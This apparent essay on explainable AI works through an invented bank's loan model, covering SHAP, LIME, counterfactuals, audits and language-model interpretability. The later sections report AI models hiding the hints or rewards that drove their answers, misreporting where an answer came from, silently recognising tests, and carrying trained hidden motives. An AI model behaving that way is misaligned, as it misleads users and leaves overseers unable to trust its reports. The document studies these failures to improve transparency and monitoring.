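Sensitivity is the probability that the test detects the behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the probability that it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. Both refer to the worst case among the models considered. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so the attributions are not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The theorem doesn't show that SHAP misleads people half the time on every model, because it exempts linear models, such as the bank's invented formula, and real networks might behave better than the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and tested whether attributions revealed which way to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all of the tests. LIME and two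 methods based on the model's slope sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

SHAP measures contributions relative to a baseline and was never meant to predict the effect of a small change, but people do use it this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the results.

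Engineers can avoid the problem by changing the feature and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model is sensitive to any of ten features. The check would never raise a false alarm and would detect more than 90% of sensitive models. To check one applicant's income, the bank needs only 31 runs to score her at £500 intervals from £30,000 to £45,000. Attributions are still useful for suggesting which features to test first.

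### Helping a decision-maker

A loan officer needs to know when to follow the system and when to overrule it. In experiments, feature attributions have done little to help people decide this, while explanations that people could easily check have helped more. Dhar and colleagues suggest that anyone designing an explanation for a doctor should ask whether to show the features that influenced a diagnosis or the system's rate of false alarms. The error rate is often more useful for deciding when to rely on the system. If the loan officer knows that the system misjudges 10% of salaried applicants and 30% of self-employed ones, she knows to examine the self-employed applicants more closely.

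A feature attribution doesn't give her this information, because it can look just as convincing when the model is useless. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, trained one model that classified breast tumours with 96% accuracy and another of the same kind on random labels. The two models' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

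Dhar and colleagues also recommend counterfactuals for people who act on a model's output. A counterfactual may direct a loan officer to a fact worth checking, such as a missed payment. Similar past cases can help too, provided they show whether those borrowers repaid. If they show only the model's earlier decisions, the officer learns that the model is consistent but not whether it is right.

### Contesting a decision or changing the next one

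An applicant contesting a bank's refusal can use a counterfactual explanation to find a wrong fact in her record, or a list of the main reasons to see what to dispute. But if she objects to the rule itself, someone at the bank has to justify it, because no explanation method produces a justification.

A person who wants a different result next time needs advice that works. It would also be fair for people in nearly identical positions to get similar advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no method can always achieve both. They call an explanation recourse sensitive if it points towards a change within the person's reach that improves the result enough, whenever such a change exists. They call it robust if a small change in a person's details never makes the explanation change abruptly.

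Suppose a bank lends up to £5,000 without security and £15,000 or more against a house, and its model refuses requests in between. Each applicant can change the amount she asks for by up to £6,000. Someone who asks for £8,000 can succeed only by asking for less, and someone who asks for £12,000 can succeed only by asking for more. If the advice changed gradually between these two amounts, an applicant somewhere in between would be told to change nothing, even though she could get a loan by changing her request. Advice that helps everyone in this range therefore has to switch suddenly from "ask for less" to "ask for more".

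Fokkema and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, any goal that depends only on a model's outputs has some model for which no explanation method is both useful and robust. Even a simple quadratic curve can cause this conflict. The result covers LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals, but it doesn't apply to every model. If anyone whose details lie between those of two approved applicants would also be approved, the closest counterfactual is both useful and robust. The bank's linear formula meets this condition.

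Fokkema and colleagues would prioritize useful advice when the two properties conflict. They also suggest listing several options, which makes sudden jumps easier to avoid. The bank could tell everyone who asks for about £10,000 that a smaller loan and a secured one are both possible.

Buchholz thinks counterfactuals don't suit people who want to change the outcome, but she and Fokkema and colleagues disagree mostly about what counts as success. For Fokkema and colleagues, a counterfactual succeeds if changing the person's details as described would get them a better output from the model. Buchholz also asks whether the person could change those details without changing others. The applicant who took a better-paid job followed advice that was right about the model, but it didn't help her because she lost her years of service. Fokkema and colleagues allow for such links between details, but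 someone has to know what they are and build them in.

The bank may also replace its model before she reapplies. Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a typical person in a German credit dataset, using a boosted-tree model. Fewer than half of these counterfactuals also worked for a logistic regression that had reached the same decision. A bank that wants people to act on its advice could promise to honour it for a fixed period, even if the model changes.

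### Why do the methods disagree?

Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to one model's prediction for one person in an income dataset. One version of SHAP gave great weight to the first feature, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth highest. Both could be right, because the methods answer different questions, and a feature can matter more for one than for the other. Such disagreement does no harm if the bank states which question each explanation answers.

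It is more worrying when the answer to a single question depends on a technical setting, as SHAP's answer depends on its baseline. The choice of model can also change the explanation. In Bordt and colleagues' work with diabetes data, a linear regression and a random forest (which averages many decision trees) made the same prediction for 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when their predictions matched.

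Even retraining the same kind of model can change the result. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their overall importance to a model. They prove that when features are correlated, no ranking can have all three of these properties:

- faithful: it reflects the importance of the features in the model
- stable: it stays the same when someone retrains the model
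- complete: it puts every feature in order, without ties.

The proof is short, and the researchers checked it in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. Two nearly equally good models may rank a pair of correlated features in opposite orders. An explanation that ranks one feature above the other must then either change between the models or be wrong about one of them. It can avoid both problems only by calling the pair a tie.

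Caraker and colleagues give the example of a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. If a bank trains the model 20 times, changing only the random numbers that start the process, SHAP may rank income first in about half of the versions and the debt ratio first in the others. The researchers found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 models and reporting ties where the order is unclear.

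The even split applies to features that are about equally useful to the model, so a clearly dominant feature should still rank first. The theorem also concerns rankings across many people, so it doesn't show that a letter about one applicant is wrong. If the bank used only one of the 20 models, a letter can describe that model correctly. But the applicant could reasonably object that the main reason the bank refused her was partly due to chance.

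### When the explainer has something to gain

An engineer who debugs a model wants to find its real faults. A bank that expects a complaint may prefer an explanation that nobody can dispute. Bordt and colleagues call the first situation cooperative and the second adversarial, and argue that post-hoc explanations fail in adversarial situations:

1. People can use an explanation to contest a decision only if it is true.
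2. A complicated model has no single true reason for its output, only many defensible descriptions of it.
3. The organisation that provides the explanation chooses among these descriptions and has an interest in the outcome.
4. Outsiders can't show that it chose wrongly, because no other description is more correct.
5. So post-hoc explanations can't do what the law wants from them when interests conflict.

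A bank can mislead applicants without lying to them. In the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person, so a bank worried about a discrimination claim could leave out any that mention age and send one about savings. A bank could also deliberately manipulate the explanations. LIME and SHAP often have the model score imaginary applicants, and a bank could make its model treat these differently from real ones, so that the explanations look innocent but no real decision changes.

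Premise 4 is the weak point. Some explanations are false, and anyone with access to the model can show when a counterfactual doesn't reverse the decision. A regulator could also fix the method, its settings and the reference group in advance, so that the bank couldn't choose them separately for each complaint. The bank would still have some discretion, because it would choose the model.

Bordt and colleagues add that checking an explanation requires access to the model, and an examiner with that access should ignore the explanation and test the decisions directly. This is good advice for a regulator, but it doesn't help an applicant who has no access and needs something to put in her appeal. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society that will not allow the organisation any discretion has to forbid opaque models and require interpretable or otherwise restricted ones.

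### Auditing for discrimination

An auditor who suspects discrimination should start with the bank's decisions. In this invented example, 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 (60%) | 420 (42%) |
| Would have repaid | 700 | 600 |
| Approved among those who would have repaid | 560 (80%) | 390 (65%) |

The first row shows a gap of 18 percentage points. Nobody could see it from the 580 refusal letters sent to group B, because each letter might truthfully mention debts or missed payments. Marginal Shapley values wouldn't reveal it either if the model doesn't use ethnicity directly.

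The gap doesn't prove discrimination, since people in group B might be less likely to repay for reasons the bank may lawfully consider. The last row addresses this by comparing only people who would have repaid. The gap shrinks only to 15 points, so differences in repayment explain little of the original gap. A real auditor would have to estimate how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. The auditor would also need enough cases, because with 50 applicants in each group, approval rates of 42% and 60% (21 and 30 approvals) could differ by chance.

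Once the audit has found a gap, explanation methods can help look for its cause, but correlated features make them unreliable. Caraker and colleagues prove that SHAP-based searches for proxies (features that stand in for a characteristic such as ethnicity) can give different results just because the model was retrained. If the auditor suspects that postcode is causing the gap, it is safer to retrain the model several times without it and check whether the gap consistently shrinks.

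Ahn (2026) points out in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* that a hiring system could recommend the same proportion of every group and still be unfair because applicants can't correct its mistakes. An audit therefore can't replace an individual's right to contest a decision.

### Making someone answerable

Explanation methods contribute least to accountability. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), an early report on the subject, already treated explanation as one of several ways to hold AI systems accountable. A SHAP chart might show that a missed payment lowered the applicant's score by 0.4, but not who decided that missed payments should count or who can reverse the refusal. For that, the bank needs other instruments:

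- **Logs** record what happened in each case: the applicant's details as the model received them, the model version, the score, the approval threshold, and anything staff changed.
- **Documentation** records the choices behind the model, such as who approved each feature, what the tests found, and which kinds of applicant the model handles badly.
- **Named owners** are people with the authority to correct mistakes, such as a manager who can reverse a refusal and another who can withdraw the model.

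Suppose the applicant complains that she missed a payment only because she was in hospital. The log shows that the missed payment took her below the threshold, and the documentation shows that nobody considered illness when the bank designed the rule. The manager can then approve her loan, and the model's owner can change how the bank treats such cases. With only the log, the bank could describe the mistake but nobody would have to fix it, while a manager without these records would have to guess what went wrong.

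The bank should also keep a record of the explanations. Zhong proposes evidence records that preserve the sources, assumptions and limitations of each explanation. For a SHAP explanation, the record would include the reference group and the version of the method. Mestre and colleagues score traceability mainly as a property of the method, but traceability also depends on whether the bank keeps its old models.

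All of these instruments can fail. Staff may never read the logs, or may be able to alter them after a complaint. An owner may lack the authority to overrule the system, in which case the bank has only decided who will be blamed when something goes wrong.

### Methods by purpose

The table matches each purpose with the method that the evidence best supports.

| Purpose | Recipient | Suitable method | Evidence | Main failure |
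|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Engineers | Attributions or extracted rules to suggest a fault, then repeated runs of the model to confirm it | LIME exposed a reliance on message headers; SHAP was close to guessing in most tests on eight datasets | Taking a contribution of zero as proof that the model ignores a feature |
| Helping a decision-maker | Loan officer | Error rates for similar cases and facts she can check | Experiments found little benefit from attributions and more from checkable explanations | A convincing explanation of a wrong output |
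| Contesting a decision | Applicant | The data used, the main reasons, and a counterfactual that someone has checked | Mostly argument; few direct tests | The bank picks the reason that is hardest to dispute |
| Changing the next decision | Applicant | Several realistic counterfactuals that the bank promises to honour | Proof that useful advice can't always be robust; fewer than half of one person's counterfactuals worked for a second model | The advice ignores side effects, or the model changes |
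| Auditing for discrimination | Regulator or independent auditor | Approval and error rates by group, and direct tests of the model | Statistical reasoning; proof that rankings of correlated features are unstable | Too few cases, or no data on group membership |
| Fixing accountability | Applicant, managers, courts | Logs, documentation and named owners, with explanations as a supplement | Mostly legal and conceptual argument | Nobody has the authority to correct the mistake |

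## Can large language models be made to serve transparency?

So far, the bank's model has read a short list of named facts and returned a score. Suppose the bank instead gives a large language model the applicant's bank statements and a letter about her circumstances, and asks it to write an assessment. The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts one token, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the assessment is finished.

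Engineers can use LIME or SHAP on large language models by removing words and watching how the output changes, but the results are harder to interpret. For example, "late" counts against the applicant in "I paid late" but not in "my late husband". Removing words also produces text that nobody would write. SHAP divides up a single number, but a 300-word assessment is a long series of choices, so an engineer could explain the probability of the word "refuse" and still not know why the model wrote the rest. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2025) treats such techniques as limited evidence of what caused an output.

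People also want different things explained. The applicant wants to know why the model gave one answer. If the model acts as an agent that looks up records and writes to employers, an auditor may want to know why it took each step. A regulator may be more interested in a lasting tendency, such as behaving better during tests than in ordinary use, which an explanation of a single refusal would not reveal.

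Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which correctly describe how the model reached its output. Language models write plausible text easily, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation is faithful.

### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. *Position* (2026) describes this as two steps:

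c ~ p(c | prompt)

a ~ p(a | prompt, c)

The model first generates reasoning from the prompt, then generates an answer from both the prompt and the reasoning. The reasoning can therefore influence the answer, which an explanation written afterwards cannot do. But because the answer also depends on the prompt, something in the prompt can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested how faithfully reasoning models explain their answers in the long chains of thought they are trained to write. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) explains that such tests put a hint about the answer into the prompt. If the model switches to the hinted answer, a faithful account should mention the hint. The models often left it out, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints only 25% of the time, according to the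 Longterm Wiki, an online reference site.

The bank could run a similar test by taking 100 applications that the model would approve and adding a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. Suppose the model now refuses 40 of them, and its reasoning mentions the note in 10 cases. In the other 30, it might give the applicants' debts as the reason, although those debts haven't changed. The bank would also have to repeat the test without the note, because these models' output is partly random and a few answers might have changed anyway.

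A hint test finds only influences that the researchers thought to plant, and it mostly catches omissions. Instructions used in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tell models to avoid both leaving out something that mattered and giving reasons that are not the real ones. *Position* describes a test for the second failure. Researchers change the factor given as decisive in the reasoning and check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If the stated reason for a refusal by the bank's model is a missed payment, the bank can delete the missed payment and run the application again. A second refusal would cast doubt on the stated reason, but would not disprove it if the model had another sufficient reason to refuse.

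Other tests alter the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) and *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describe several that Lanham and colleagues developed in 2023.

| What researchers do | What should happen if the answer depends on the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Ask for an answer without any reasoning | The answer often changes |
| Cut the reasoning short | The answer often changes |
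| Insert a mistake | The mistake affects the answer |
| Rephrase the reasoning without changing its meaning | The answer stays the same |
| Replace the reasoning with meaningless tokens | The answer often changes |

These tests show whether the reasoning affects the answer, but not whether the reasoning is complete. A model could pass all five and still leave the manager's note out of its reasoning.

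The results of such tests vary. *Lie to Me* cites a study in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than comparable non-reasoning models, but the study used only one kind of hint, which suggested that the user favoured an answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports "silent error corrections", in which a model makes a mistake in its written reasoning that doesn't carry over to its answer. Papers also disagree about the effect of model size. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* reports that Lanham and colleagues found larger models generally more faithful, while *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites the same work as evidence that larger models are especially likely to be unfaithful.

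*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of an omission by a model. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. Without further instructions, it always gave one. When a line of code in the prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The setting is artificial, and the researchers found that the behaviour was sensitive to the exact prompt.

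Some of the variation may depend on the difficulty of the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites 2025 work that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. It also cites a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. If so, written reasoning is a more reliable guide to a long mathematical proof than to the bank's loan refusals, which a strong model could probably decide without writing anything down.

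### What can features and circuits explain?

Researchers can also look inside the model. As it processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Some of these come from neurons, small units that respond to patterns in the text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe what a neuron contributes to the rest of the network:

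contribution = neuron's activation × a fixed list of numbers

If a neuron responded only to missed payments, an engineer could follow its effect quite easily. But early studies found neurons that seemed to do several unrelated jobs, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, separate models that rewrite an activation h as a sum of simpler parts:

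h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction the autoencoder learns, usually called a feature, each a is the strength of that feature in this case, and b is a constant. Training pushes most of the strengths to zero, so only a few features describe any one activation. People can label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. There may be millions of features, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses language models to write the labels and then scores how good they are.

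A circuit is a group of features or neurons that work together to produce an output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced one in a case where Claude Opus 4.6 misreported what it had done. A user asked an arithmetic question whose answer was 491 and told the model to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy.

An attribution graph estimates how strongly each feature affects a particular output. Here it showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was reading the question, before it used the tool. The final answer drew on both this early result and the tool's, but more on the early one. The user got the right number but a false impression of where it came from, which would matter to anyone auditing the model's actions.

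The features in such an explanation may capture only part of what the model does. One test is to replace the real activations with the autoencoder's version and see how well the model still works. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at one point in a network usually reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This was a rough extrapolation about the autoencoders of 2024, but it shows why an engineer should check how much a set of features leaves out before relying on a circuit built from them.

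Newer work reduces the dependence on autoencoders. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which lists the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. In their preliminary tests, the new version found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning better than earlier versions did.

Shone and Dunlap went back to studying individual neurons in models whose weights are public. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately trained into a model, so this kind of analysis can reveal dispositions as well as explain answers. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for removing hazardous knowledge from a model seemed only to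 hide it. A regulator who relied on the developer's assurance, or on the model's answers, could easily have missed that.

### Can a second model put activations into words?

Interpreting a list of active features still takes an expert. Some researchers therefore train a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. *LatentQA* trains one to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. The training requires examples where researchers already know roughly what the activations contain, and these are hard to get.

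The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doesn't need known answers for its main training. It uses two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description of it, z.
2. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the original activation.
3. Training rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activation accurately, and improves the reconstructor at the same time.

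The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction / average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. At 0.7, the error is 30% of what guessing the mean would give. Before the main training, the two copies learned to work with summaries of ordinary text, which gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. The finished versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

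This score does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle have developed a private code. The researchers checked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a hungry animal, and the description at the end of the first line suggested that the rhyme would end with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted the change back into numbers and added it to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

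The descriptions helped with investigations. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language, and the descriptions referred to that language well before the model wrote any of it. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes another test, in which an automated auditor had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. That is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time.

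When Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while programming, it found signs in 16% of cases that the model recognised the test, though the model never mentioned this in its own text. Anthropic found similar signs on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations.

These figures depend on how the researchers counted. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any token's description referred to a test. If each description had a 0.5% chance of mistakenly referring to a test, and the mistakes were independent, this rule would flag 22% of transcripts. The low figure for real conversations is reassuring, because the researchers applied the same rule there. Rewriting the tests to be more realistic also lowered the rate, as we would expect if the method measured something real. But nobody can check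 directly what the model represented, so the percentages are better for comparing situations than for stating how often a model recognises a test.

The descriptions also contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than specific claims, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. Anyone can catch mistakes about the text by reading it, but mistakes about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch, so the researchers look for other evidence before trusting a description.

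Buijsman replied to Durán and Jongsma that most explanation tools are not themselves opaque. That reply doesn't apply to a verbaliser, because it is itself a large language model. Trust in it therefore has to depend on tests like the one with the rhyme.

For now, this is a tool for engineers and auditors. It needs access to a model's activations, which a bank that rents a model over the internet normally doesn't have. It also takes a lot of computation, because the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for every activation. At 300 tokens each, describing a 1,000-token assessment in full would take 300,000 tokens.

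### Is full understanding still worth seeking?

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because a complete account has proved difficult and investigators need answers about misbehaviour that has already happened. Tools that translate activations into text have made more progress, and Anthropic bases some of its working monitors on them, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

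The case for continuing to seek a full account runs roughly as follows:

1. Tools that look for particular faults find only the faults that someone looks for or happens to come across.
2. To trust a model with serious decisions, people need to know the limits of what it will do, including in situations nobody has tested.
3. Only a thorough understanding of the mechanism could establish those limits.
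4. So researchers should keep trying to get one, even if partial tools are more useful today.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that if people could look inside models, they might be able to block every trick for getting forbidden information out of them. At present, people discover each trick by trying it.

Premise 3 is too strong, because engineers can limit a system from outside. The bank doesn't need to understand a model to stop it from approving loans above a certain amount. The premise is more plausible for limits that nobody can enforce from outside, such as a rule that the model must never treat applicants worse because of their religion.

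The argument also gives researchers little reason to continue if full understanding is unattainable. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, thinks full understanding is closer than most of the field believes. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the neuron responses examined had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

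Cammarata argues that much of the apparent confusion in what neurons detect came from poor tools and from neurons expanding to detect related things. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy" and went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". If the things a neuron detects are related in this way, researchers may be able to study the network directly instead of first untangling it with an autoencoder.

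Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Even if researchers knew what each neuron responds to, they would still have to work out how millions of them combine to refuse a loan. A complete account might also be too long for anyone to read. Automated tools could use it to check the model, but someone would still have to produce a short explanation for the applicant and show that it left out nothing important.

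### Should developers keep reasoning readable?

Developers influence how much of a model's reasoning appears in words. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls readable reasoning a new but fragile opportunity and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it. It is fragile partly because training can accidentally damage it. If developers reward reasoning that looks acceptable, a model may learn to write acceptable reasoning while its answers still depend on something else.

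There are signs that models are becoming harder to monitor. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute defines monitorability as how well people can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Its *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful ways of monitoring could get worse as AI develops. Winter argues in *Suspicious Minds* (Lawfare, 2026) that developers should not make their models more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise them, because this undermines accountability.

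None of them quantifies the drawbacks of readable reasoning, though some are easy to see. If the bank's model writes 800 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token answer, it produces nine times as much text as it would for the answer alone. The customer waits longer, because the model writes its tokens one after another, and the bank pays more. If the model settled on its answer after the first 200 tokens, the other 600 tokens of reasoning added to the bill without affecting the decision.

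The effect on capability is less clear. A model that had to put every useful step into words might do worse than one that could work partly in its activations, but it might also make fewer mistakes because it had to work methodically. Developers could measure the effect as they do for interpretable models, by comparing the best system they can build with the best one whose reasoning passes tests of faithfulness. Until they publish such comparisons, buyers can't tell whether a loss of readable reasoning was necessary for a real improvement or merely a side effect of training.

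The bank can avoid much of the problem by using the language model only to fill in a form. The model could read the applicant's letter and statements and enter her income, debts and missed payments. The bank could then use a table of points to make the decision. Staff and the applicant could check each entry against the documents without needing to know how the model read them. But the decision would leave out anything the form had no place for, such as her stay in hospital.

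### What does a fluent explanation add?

A language model can also explain another system's decisions by turning the output of a method such as SHAP into ordinary prose. In *Explainability in Context*, Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025) favour producing an explanation by other methods, letting experts refine it, and only then having a language model put it into words for people without technical training. Their case studies illustrate the idea but don't test whether it improves readers' understanding.

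A large language model could help an applicant who can't read a chart of Shapley values by giving her the same information in her own language and answering when she asks what a term means. But the model's explanation contains no more evidence than the chart, and it can easily contain less.

When the bank compared the applicant with the average applicant, her income had the largest Shapley value. A language model might write: "Your income was the main reason for our decision, and you would qualify if you earned as much as our average customer." The first claim holds only for that comparison, and the second is false because an average income would still leave her below the threshold. The chart only divided up the difference between two scores, but the model's explanation treats it as showing what would happen if she earned more.

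Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, built a system to prevent such mistakes in medical explanations. It puts the prediction and its SHAP values into a fixed record. One language model plans the explanation for a patient, a clinician or a data scientist, a second writes it, and a third checks it against the record and can send it back up to twice. In one stroke case, the draft for the patient listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, although both had counted against it. The third model caught the error and gave the draft 2 out of 5.

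In evaluations on diabetes and stroke prediction, the system's explanations for patients and clinicians were preferred to those of 11 alternatives. For data scientists, simpler systems that used a single prompt did better. A preference doesn't show that readers understood the prediction, since an explanation can persuade people without informing them. The reviewer also checks the text only against the SHAP values, so if these describe the model poorly, an explanation that passes its check will too.

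The bank can use an ordinary program, rather than a language model, to catch reversed directions by comparing every number and sign in a letter with the record. For a standard refusal with three reasons, a fixed template would be cheaper and couldn't add a fourth. A language model is more useful when the applicant replies with a question the template doesn't cover. The bank should then send her the record along with the answer, so that she or an adviser can check the answer against the record.

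## How is a principle turned into requirements that can be tested?

A bank can promise every refused applicant a clear explanation, but nobody can test whether its system provides one until "clear" is defined more exactly. Ibo van de Poel, whose account of embodied value was discussed earlier, has proposed a three-level values hierarchy for defining such terms. The top level is a value, such as transparency. The middle level contains norms, which state what the value demands in a particular setting. The bottom level contains design requirements, which are measurable conditions.

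Designers can read the hierarchy in both directions. Going down, each level specifies the one above it more exactly. Going up, each level exists for the sake of the one above, so a requirement that serves no norm can go. Here is how the bank might work out what transparency demands for the loan applicant, with invented figures:

| Norm | Requirement | How the system could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The letter gives the real reasons | In a random sample of 200 letters, making the change named in the letter reverses the model's decision in at least 196 | An update changes the model but not the software that writes the letters |
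| The applicant can understand them | At least 80 of 100 test readers can name the main reason and pick out a change that would have led to approval | Readers take a comparison with the average applicant for advice |
| She can correct a mistake | The letter lists the facts the bank used, and 95% of people who report an error get a new decision within ten working days | Nobody has the authority to reopen a case |
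| She hears in time to act | The bank sends 99% of letters within seven days | Letters wait for a signature |

If only 71 of the 100 readers understand the letter, the system fails, even if its explanations are accurate. The result also depends on which readers happen to be picked. A letter that 75% of all applicants would understand has about a 15% chance of passing with 100 readers, so the bank may want to test it on more.

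Each step down the hierarchy is a judgement that people can dispute. One designer might think transparency requires giving reasons for a refusal, while another might think it requires publishing the lending rules. The bank could also meet a requirement in a way that defeats the norm. A letter that says only "your income was too low" would do well with test readers, even if the missed payment mattered just as much. The bank should also check from the bottom up, by asking whether applicants whose letters passed the test found errors or made better plans.

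### What should the organisation publish?

An applicant can't tell whether these requirements are reasonable unless the bank discloses them. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2021) call this kind of disclosure design publicity, and divide it into four parts:

- Value transparency gives the system's goal. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay.
- Translation transparency shows how the designers turned the goal into something measurable. The bank might count anyone who falls 90 days behind within two years as a defaulter.
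- Performance transparency gives the tests and their results.
- Consistency transparency provides evidence that the system applies the same rules to everyone.

Their justification, like the case for accuracy, rests on Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, but they also require the procedure to have an acceptable goal and apply the same rules to everyone. The approach therefore works for opaque systems.

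Translation is the part applicants are least likely to learn about otherwise. A woman who once fell 100 days behind and then repaid everything would discover that the bank treats people like her as defaulters. She could object to that definition without knowing anything about the model. But she wouldn't learn from design publicity why the bank refused her, or whether anyone would listen to her objection.

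Buijsman (2024) accepts most of this but thinks it concentrates too much on the algorithm. Staff may ignore a system's good advice, and a fair algorithm can contribute to an unfair procedure. People also care about how an organisation treats them. Buijsman cites an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019) in which an algorithm divided goods among groups of people. Explaining the algorithm's basic rules did not make it seem fairer, but letting people discuss and change the result did. However, 80% of the groups changed nothing, and Buijsman notes that the discussion may have shown people that they couldn't improve on the result.

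Buijsman's alternative, value-based transparency, covers the whole decision procedure. The organisation discloses:

1. the values it considered relevant
2. what it took each value to mean
3. how it measures each one
4. how well the procedure scores, and whether the scores hold up over time
5. which values conflicted, and how it chose between them.

For contestability, the bank might report how many people appealed, how many succeeded and how long they waited. Scores matter because a description of what developers intended shows little about how well a system works. Amsterdam's public entry for a model used to look for illegal holiday lets explained how its developers had tried to avoid overfitting, but Buijsman points out that the same text could describe a model with 60% or 99% accuracy.

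This gives journalists and regulators more information, and it lets an applicant see whether appeals ever succeed. The applicant still needs her letter, because Buijsman deliberately leaves out individual decisions. The organisation also writes its own list of values. An outsider may notice that one is missing, but the framework doesn't require the organisation to add it, and it doesn't set a passing score.

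### Grading transparency by audience

IEEE 7001 (2021), a standard from the international engineers' association, sets grades for the transparency of autonomous systems, from robots to software that recommends loans. It has a separate scale, from 0 (no transparency) to 5, for each of five audiences: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The table applies the users' scale to an invented version of the bank's software, whose users are loan officers.

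| Level | What users get, in outline | Does the bank provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents that explain how the system works, with examples | Yes |
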